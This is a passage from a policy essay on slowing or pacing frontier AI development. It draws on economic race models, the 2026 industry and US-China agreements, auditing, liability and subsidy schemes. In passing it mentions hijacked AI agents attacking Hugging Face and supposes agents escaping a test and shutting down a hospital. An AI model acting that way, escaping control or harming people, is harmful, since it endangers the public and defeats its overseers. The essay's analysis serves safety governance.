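AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so their rivals can't see how advanced they are. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a delay between developing a capability and revealing it. A firm that breaks an arrangement can race unnoticed until the delay ends. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lasting lead.

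An arrangement can survive a longer delay when the danger is greater. With the same numbers as before and a discount rate of 15%, the formula gives a limit of about ten weeks if the hazard is 0.052 a year, and about a year if it is 0.06. Pacing can survive any delay if the hazard is above 0.15, but it wouldn't last even with complete openness if the hazard is below 0.05.

The model may understate the problem because it treats a hidden AI model as harmless until its release. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal OpenAI research model.

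In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can return to racing if one cheats, which gives both a reason not to cheat. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose their precautions only once, which is why the race becomes more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. A team that learns its rival is close behind can't propose a truce or wait to see what the rival does, so it protects its position by cutting safety.

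Information about rivals is therefore most useful when the rivals already have an arrangement to protect. Its usefulness also depends on what they learn. For example, an evaluator could confirm that a lab was keeping to a limit without revealing how close the lab's next model was to a competitor's. This would reassure the competitor and give it no new reason to hurry.

### How much could a common rule achieve?

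Gan compares what happens when three AI labs race and when they follow a common rule. His model covers a takeoff, the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. When the labs race, they choose 50% and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs themselves, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%.

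The table compares several policies in Gan's model. His formula for the length of a takeoff gives the figures of 20 and 16 months.

| What the labs do | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's pace | About 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
| All race but spend 25% of computing on safety, up from 5% | About 16 months | 54% |
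| A common rule delays every lab by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule has no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

These results depend on assumed inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed the 50%. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is only 5 to 10%. When Gan starts from 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the chance to about 4%. If the starting figure is below about 12%, labs in his model don't race at that speed, however strong the competition.

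The 69-month figure is also based on computing power doubling every six months throughout. By the end, each lab would have nearly 2,900 times as much as it started with, and the rule would let it use only 0.06% of that for capability research. It is hard to imagine a government setting such a rule. A one-year delay is closer to what people have proposed, but in the model it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. The comparison between policies is therefore more useful than any single percentage.

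When one lab slows down alone, it achieves only about a quarter of what the full common rule does. Its rivals cut capability research from 50% of their computing to 35%, because each now has a better chance of winning and so more to lose in a catastrophe.

Publishing research would work much better in theory. If every lab published its findings on making AI more capable as soon as it had them, no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each lab would take the whole danger into account. The labs would then voluntarily slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, a lab that published a few months late would still have a head start, and some labs would keep their best ideas private. Foreign rivals could also use the published research, a possibility Gan's model leaves out.

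Audits that improve safety without limiting speed are only partly effective, because labs race harder when the race is safer. When every lab uses 25% of its computing for safety, capability research rises from 50% to 75% and the takeoff gets shorter. The chance of catastrophe still falls by 21 percentage points, more than when one lab slows down alone. If a common rule also limited speed, the same share of computing for safety would lower the chance to about 4%.

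Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh find that such a pledge could sometimes hold. They disagree mainly because the labs in Gan's model each choose one speed for the whole takeoff and can't punish a rival that cheats. A voluntary slowdown is therefore more plausible if labs can quickly find out when a rival breaks it.

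### What the companies tried

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. The signatories thus wanted to make a slowdown possible, whether or not it proved necessary.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues were not sure that the benefits of pacing AI development would outweigh the harm, but they agreed that the government should prepare for it. They proposed deciding in advance at what point automated AI research becomes too dangerous. A company that passed that point would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work, or to getting existing AI into wider use.

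Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* summarises his three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits outside evaluators and gives them access much like an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, with a waiver from competition law.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with China, at four levels that run from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

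Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Supporting the whole plan required little of these companies, since the first step was the only one a company could take without a new law or an agreement with its rivals.

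President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

Less than three weeks later, on 29 September, Trump did sign an agreement with the industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed. According to Gan, the accord calls for four layers of protection at each company. Internal controls monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team makes sure those controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then examines the company, and an independent committee of its board oversees the results.

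The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, and it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the race therefore stays as fast as before, though the audits could lower the danger by improving safety work. The text says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law eventually, but even a binding version would let each company decide how fast to move.

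On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for rules that would affect the speed of AI development. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argued that a single company could put the public at risk by backing out of its voluntary commitments. His five rules would require companies to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. If a model's abilities passed certain limits and safeguards had not kept pace, the government could block its training or use.

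The remaining rule would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try this itself, but with a wait of only 14 days. One would expect a competitive company to choose a shorter wait, since even 60 days is longer than most models stay in the lead.

Companies also paused some of their work during these months, but this bound nobody else. Pressure for a wider pause was growing in places. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of superintelligence and said researchers needed to leave the "default path". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

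### What Washington and Beijing agreed

*China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the industry's support for pacing "a response to Chinese competition" and wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". But it also argued that the two countries should cooperate on risks neither can manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Chinese standards officials have also warned that AI may go beyond human control.

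The New Indian Express uses the model by Roussel and colleagues to argue that Amodei should have put more effort into convincing China of the danger and less into restricting its chips. His essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

Two weeks after the essay, the governments agreed to share some of that information. When Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended on 25 September, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Its name is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the American text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "Super intelligence"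 is Trump's name for AI in general, so the talks aren't limited to systems that far surpass people.

A warning channel could stop an accident from becoming a conflict, though it wouldn't slow anyone down. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and shut down a Chinese hospital. Without a quick explanation, Beijing might reasonably take it for an attack. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. He says the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and probably employ technical staff to handle the reports.

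In a November speech, Bessent said that work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Such exchanges could make both countries' models safer without slowing either country down, so they are easier to agree on than pacing.

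Trump and Xi met again in China that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. That would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but according to VOA, the two governments didn't include it in any written statement. Without a text, it is unclear whether an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds counts as involved.

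Trump also said on the trip that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither country much wants to lock in its current position.

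### What would inspectors have to check?

How hard an agreement is to check depends on what it limits. For a waiting period, inspectors would need to know when a model finished training and whether anybody used it for research too soon. A company's internal records should show both. A limit on capability research is harder to check, because inspectors would have to sort a company's computing by purpose, and much of it serves several purposes. For example, a developer might describe the same experiment as safety research or as product improvement.

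The stricter the limit, the more accurate inspectors would have to be. Under Gan's common rule with no cap on the delay, a lab that secretly diverted 1% of its computing power to capability research would use about 17 times its allowance. His rule that caps the delay at a year allows 7.7%, so diverting 1% would matter much less.

Amodei's third level of coordination with China is a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. He cites the Cold War missile agreements as a precedent. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles but can't measure how fast AI is improving itself. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also argued, on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, that nobody can measure where the frontier is.

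Checks inside companies are already possible, since Anthropic has let evaluators in. But evaluators could support a joint slowdown only if other labs heard about a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators help by shortening the time before a rival can respond, which an audit read only by the company's own board doesn't do.

Checks between countries are far less advanced, because neither government can easily see what the other's developers are doing in private. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and developers would keep enough information to show inspectors how they had produced it. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile them in secret.

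A system like that would suit a limit on huge training runs better than a limit on the pace of research. The first stage of training now probably takes up little of the leading labs' computing power, and much of the rest goes to work that is harder to classify, such as models practising tasks or helping researchers. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up developing verification technology for countries that don't trust each other, so they evidently don't think it is ready.

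The 1963 test ban covered only the explosions that countries could detect from outside, and a first agreement on AI could also start with what is easy to see. For example, the United States and China could promise not to let companies publish the weights of models whose hacking ability exceeds a certain level. Any breach would be public. This wouldn't slow the work inside laboratories, but it would give each government some experience of the other keeping a promise about AI.

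### Would pacing create a cartel?

Companies that agree to slow down together risk violating American competition law, even if their motive is safety. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act forbids. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection. Gan notes that under Justice Department guidance, officials weigh the benefits of a qualifying joint venture or safety standard against the harm to competition. He thinks the law could distinguish standards for safety and research from agreements on prices or output.

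In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can slow down without an agreement, only because each is watching the other. American antitrust law generally punishes agreements, not similar behaviour, but labs that regularly told each other their plans to build trust might create evidence of an agreement. Congress could remove this problem by passing an exemption or by setting the limit itself, so that companies would be obeying the government instead of each other.

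Critics also suspect that Amodei wants protection from competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle", because only large companies could afford to comply. The economist George Stigler argued more generally in the 1970s that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Anthropic was also about to sell shares when Amodei published his September essay, so it had an interest in looking responsible.

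Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on how the government writes it. Paperwork and compulsory audits cost a small company more relative to its revenue than a large one, but a speed limit that applies only to the most capable models restrains the leaders and gives smaller rivals time to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, the leading firm stops and waits for the other one, so a company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for it.

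Gan's common rule is better for the leading labs, because it delays every lab equally and so preserves their order. It also shifts computing power from research to serving customers, which could be very profitable if no rival was about to release a better model. A slowdown could therefore make leading companies richer and everyone safer. To limit this unfair advantage, legislators could exempt developers whose models are well below the frontier until they reach it.

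## What would raise safety investment while rivalry lasts?

Competitors who can't agree to slow down might still invest more in safety if safety cost them less, if accidents cost them more, or if winning were worth less. Governments and customers could bring about these changes. But a measure that binds only one country's developers may leave foreign rivals unconstrained.

### Making safety cheaper

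The simplest way to lower the cost of safety is to share safety research. If one developer works out how to stop a hijacked AI agent from leaking passwords and publishes the method, every other developer can use it without repeating the research. This requires no law, and a Chinese company that adopts the method makes Americans safer too. But a company that pays for such research gets only part of the benefit, so it has reason to fund too little of it. Governments can add grants, but so far these have been small. The UK AI Security Institute started its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million, less than Anthropic now spends on computing in five hours.

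AI could lower the cost much further by doing alignment research itself, but the same models also speed up capability research. If both go ten times as fast, safety research is no closer to keeping up, and people have less time to notice mistakes. Researchers also have to check the results, because they can't rely on a model they don't trust to assess whether its successor is safe. Automated alignment research therefore helps most if developers put more of their AI labour into safety than into capabilities, or if safety research is easier to automate than capability research.

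Faster safety research makes it easier for firms to pace AI development together, but it might not end a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can still get stuck racing even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. For this result, they assume that danger rises in proportion to how far AI exceeds the safety threshold.

### When developers spend a safety gain on speed

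Suppose a new monitoring tool halves the chance that an AI agent does serious damage in an hour of unsupervised work. A company could keep its agents' hours the same and halve its risk. It could also let them work unsupervised for twice as long, getting more done than its rivals at the same risk. The second response is called risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which competition can cause enough risk compensation to wipe out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough.

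Whether that happens depends on whether a company can still gain performance by taking more risk. A careless company may already be building the most powerful system it can, with any further improvement prohibitively expensive. When safety gets cheaper, that company becomes safer because it has no practical way to turn the savings into performance. A more careful company has been giving up some performance for safety, so it can use the savings to win some of that performance back. Small safety advances may therefore help most when developers are careless, and only very large ones are sure to help when developers are already fairly careful. Modeling Cooperation notes that the model leaves out the possibility that safety research also makes more powerful systems possible, in which case even careless companies could turn safety advances into performance.

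Gan finds a smaller loss. He assumes that labs learn 25% more from each month of safety research. If they kept to the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66%. They speed up because, once development is safer, waiting another month reduces the danger by less. Across the improvements Gan tried, this speeding up cancelled 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

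Nobody has measured risk compensation at AI companies, but economists have long argued about it in driving. Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that Americans drove more dangerously once their cars were safer, which cancelled the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belt laws saved lives, with little sign of riskier driving. That is encouraging, but AI companies may well compensate more than drivers do, because they can lose customers to faster competitors.

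### Compute prices and subsidies

Governments could also change the price of computing, which developers need for both safety and performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that each buy computing power and divide it between the two. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, but it can also make the system harder to keep safe. A developer's safety, *s*, is

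*s* = *A* × *K*ᵅ / *p*ᶿ

where *K* is the computing power it spends on safety, *p* is its performance and *A* is how productive its safety work is. The exponent α measures how strongly safety responds to computing, and θ measures how much harder safety gets as performance rises. Performance responds to its own share of the computing with an exponent β. The developer's chance of avoiding a disaster is *s*/(1 + *s*), so an *s* of 4 means 80%.

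When developers are identical, more expensive computing makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a tax makes every developer buy half as much computing, split between safety and performance in the same proportions as before. If θ is 2, a developer's chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80% to 85%, because weaker systems are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls from 80% to 77%, because the loss of safety computing matters more. The value of θ for frontier models is unknown, so nobody can say whether such a tax would help.

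A government could instead subsidise a single developer. If the subsidy were large enough, rivals could hardly compete, and the developer could afford both to win and to be very safe. A small subsidy can make matters worse, since it pays for more performance without ending the contest. The case for a large subsidy depends on the favoured developer caring only about winning. A company that wants more powerful AI for its own sake, or to sell, might keep pushing for it even without a close rival.

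Helping the more careful developer can also backfire, because a reckless rival may cut safety further to keep up. Under some assumptions it is better to subsidise the reckless one, which can take more care once it has a comfortable lead. Jensen and colleagues find a clear case for helping the more careful developer only when the winner alone can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. They solved the model for many sets of numbers, so they describe their results as robust observations, not proofs.

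A tax on computing in one country would leave foreign rivals with cheaper computing, much as a subsidy to them would. Grants reserved for safety work avoid that problem, but a company may use them to replace money it would have spent on safety anyway.

### Making accidents more expensive

There is some evidence from other industries that liability for harm encourages better products. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American manufacturers with higher liability costs generally did more product research, although research fell when the costs became very high.

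The European Union is extending product liability to software, including AI. Its member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. People harmed by a defective product won't have to prove that its maker was careless. If the maker is outside the EU, they can claim from its importer or its representative in the EU, so foreign companies don't automatically escape liability. But only individuals can claim compensation, so a company couldn't use the rules if an AI agent broke into its network.

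Since no developer could pay the damages from a catastrophe, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A developer would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk while it still had the money. Under such a rule, the attack on Hugging Face might have cost OpenAI far more than the repairs.

Regulators can fine AI developers before an accident happens. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The rules cover American and Chinese companies that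 offer models in the EU, but not systems used only for military purposes. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the previous year's turnover understates what it can afford. Its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion would limit a fine in 2026 to about $138 million, less than one day's revenue in the third quarter. If its fourth quarter matches its third, the limit for 2027 will be about $1.5 billion. That is closer to what a four-week delay might cost, but the power to take a model off the European market is still the greater threat.

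Heavier penalties have drawbacks too. The Anh Han and his co-authors model a race in which others can punish unsafe developers or reward safe ones in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020). Strong punishment can make development safer even when imposing it takes substantial resources. But if punishment is too effective, it also slows development where the risk is low and the public would gain from speed. Jensen and colleagues point out that rewards don't have this problem in that model.

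### Who checks the auditors?

A fine deters a company only if it expects someone to find the problem. Mandatory audits can help, but an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories polluted less, the economists reported in 2013.

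This evidence is better than any we have for AI audits, although pollution is much easier to measure than the chance that a model misbehaves. It suggests that AI companies shouldn't choose and pay their own auditors, and that someone should occasionally repeat the auditors' tests.

American states have less reach than the EU. Illinois's audit law can bind developers that do business in the state, but Illinois can do little against a Chinese company that publishes a model's weights from abroad. A state with strict rules also risks losing federal AI funding under the White House's Action Plan.

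### Which company should the rules bind?

Many AI products are made by two companies. One develops a general model and the other adapts it, for instance into software for hospitals. Regulating only the second company can make the product less safe, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025).

A simple version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how. Suppose customers pay 2 for each unit of safety in the finished product, and the companies split that money equally. Each company's cost is half the square of the amount of safety it adds.

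| Minimum safety required | Added by the developer | Added by the hospital software company | Safety of the product | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| 1.8 in the finished product | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 and 0.18 |
| 1.2 in the model and 2.4 in the finished product | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 and 1.68 |

Under the weak rule in the second row, the developer can stop investing in safety because it knows the other company must meet the minimum by itself. When both must meet a suitable standard, the product is safer and both earn more. Without such a rule, each company does too little safety work because it pays the full cost of that work but gets only half the revenue.

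This result is a good reason for the rules to cover the developer. Otherwise, a foreign developer could sell a carelessly built AI model to domestic companies and leave them to fix it. The next theoretical model, however, does not lead to the same result.

### Making the buyer pay for safety

Businesses that use an AI model suffer when it fails, so they have reason to pay for a safer one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a provider that sells access to its model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, travel agencies use a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation.

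The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, for instance by collecting extra training data. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, which can be higher if the model causes fewer accidents. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers.

Tsoy's main result is that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, while the provider may invest less. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole. Suppose five firms sell fairly similar products (0.5 on a scale from unrelated to identical), and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, each firm then aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximise their combined profit.

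The provider's safety work, by contrast, helps every firm, but if the provider has only half the bargaining power, it keeps at most half of what that work saves the firms. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they don't because they negotiate separately.

Rivalry can raise safety investment when the firms that invest also pay for the accidents. But more rivals don't always mean more safety, because each extra firm reduces the others' sales, and a firm with fewer sales has less to gain from preventing accidents.

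Tsoy also compares several policies:

- Minimum standards for the provider or the firms never reduce total safety investment. If they are too strict, firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.
- Dividing existing liability between the provider and the firms makes no difference to safety, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees.
- Extra liability for the provider raises safety investment if better training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise it mainly reduces profits, which leaves less to gain from investing.
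- Subsidies work best when they go to the firms if the firms are doing safety work of their own, and to the provider if they aren't.

The first result conflicts with the backfiring effect that Laufer and colleagues found. One likely reason is that they assume the companies agree on how to share revenue before anyone invests, so the developer can't charge more for a safer model. Tsoy assumes the provider invests first and negotiates afterwards. How AI companies write their contracts may therefore affect whether weak rules backfire.

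Pressure from buyers isn't legally binding. It also affects foreign providers that sell to the same customers, but it works less well for open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away can't charge for making it safer, and in Tsoy's calculations firms that use open-weight models generally end up with less safety overall. Tsoy's model is untested, assumes perfect enforcement of any rules and excludes catastrophic risks, which fall largely on people other than the buyer.

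Governments are large buyers too, and they could require protection for outsiders in their contracts. The Pentagon's 30-day rule pushes suppliers the other way.

### Shrinking the prize

Developers also have less reason to cut corners if winning brings them less. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away a large share of any extreme profits. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack added this promise to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

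The clause makes losing less painful, because some of the winner's profit goes to causes that the losers also value. This lowers enmity, *e*, the measure of how much a team minds losing. If companies pledge a share τ of the prize, enmity falls to

*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*)

where *d* is how bad a company considers it to give the prize away, on a scale from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). A *d* of 0.4 means that a company values a donated dollar at 60 cents.

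The table applies the model to a leader that is 0.3 ahead of its closest rival in capability, when *e* is 1, *d* is 0.4 and every company knows the others' capabilities. Winning safely and keeping the whole prize would be worth 1.

| Share of the prize pledged | Enmity after the pledge | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Each rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
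| 50% | 0.63 | 52% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0% | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The leader does better after pledging to give away four-fifths of its winnings, because without the pledge it would probably cause a disaster and win nothing. Companies gain most from the clause when the race is most dangerous. A leader so far ahead that it would take full precautions anyway gains nothing by signing. The zero in the last row also depends on the model's assumption that complete safety is possible.

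The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single Chinese company could block it by refusing. Governments that want military power may not care much about the profits, and they can't donate a military advantage to charity. The promise is also hard to make believable, because a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts meant to enforce it.

OpenAI's history gives another reason for doubt. In 2019 it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, long before any investor had reached it. A tax on extreme profits would be harder for a company to escape and wouldn't need its consent, but it would bind only companies that the taxing country could reach.

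Another approach is to reduce the advantage of arriving first. In Gan's model, halving that advantage cuts capability research from 50% of computing power to 8% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. That is slightly better than making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety. Doubling the advantage raises the chance of catastrophe to 81%. Rules that help customers move their data and software to another provider could reduce the advantage, since the first company couldn't lock them in. But if switching became so easy that most customers always used whichever model was currently best, even a short lead could bring in a lot of money, and companies might hurry more.
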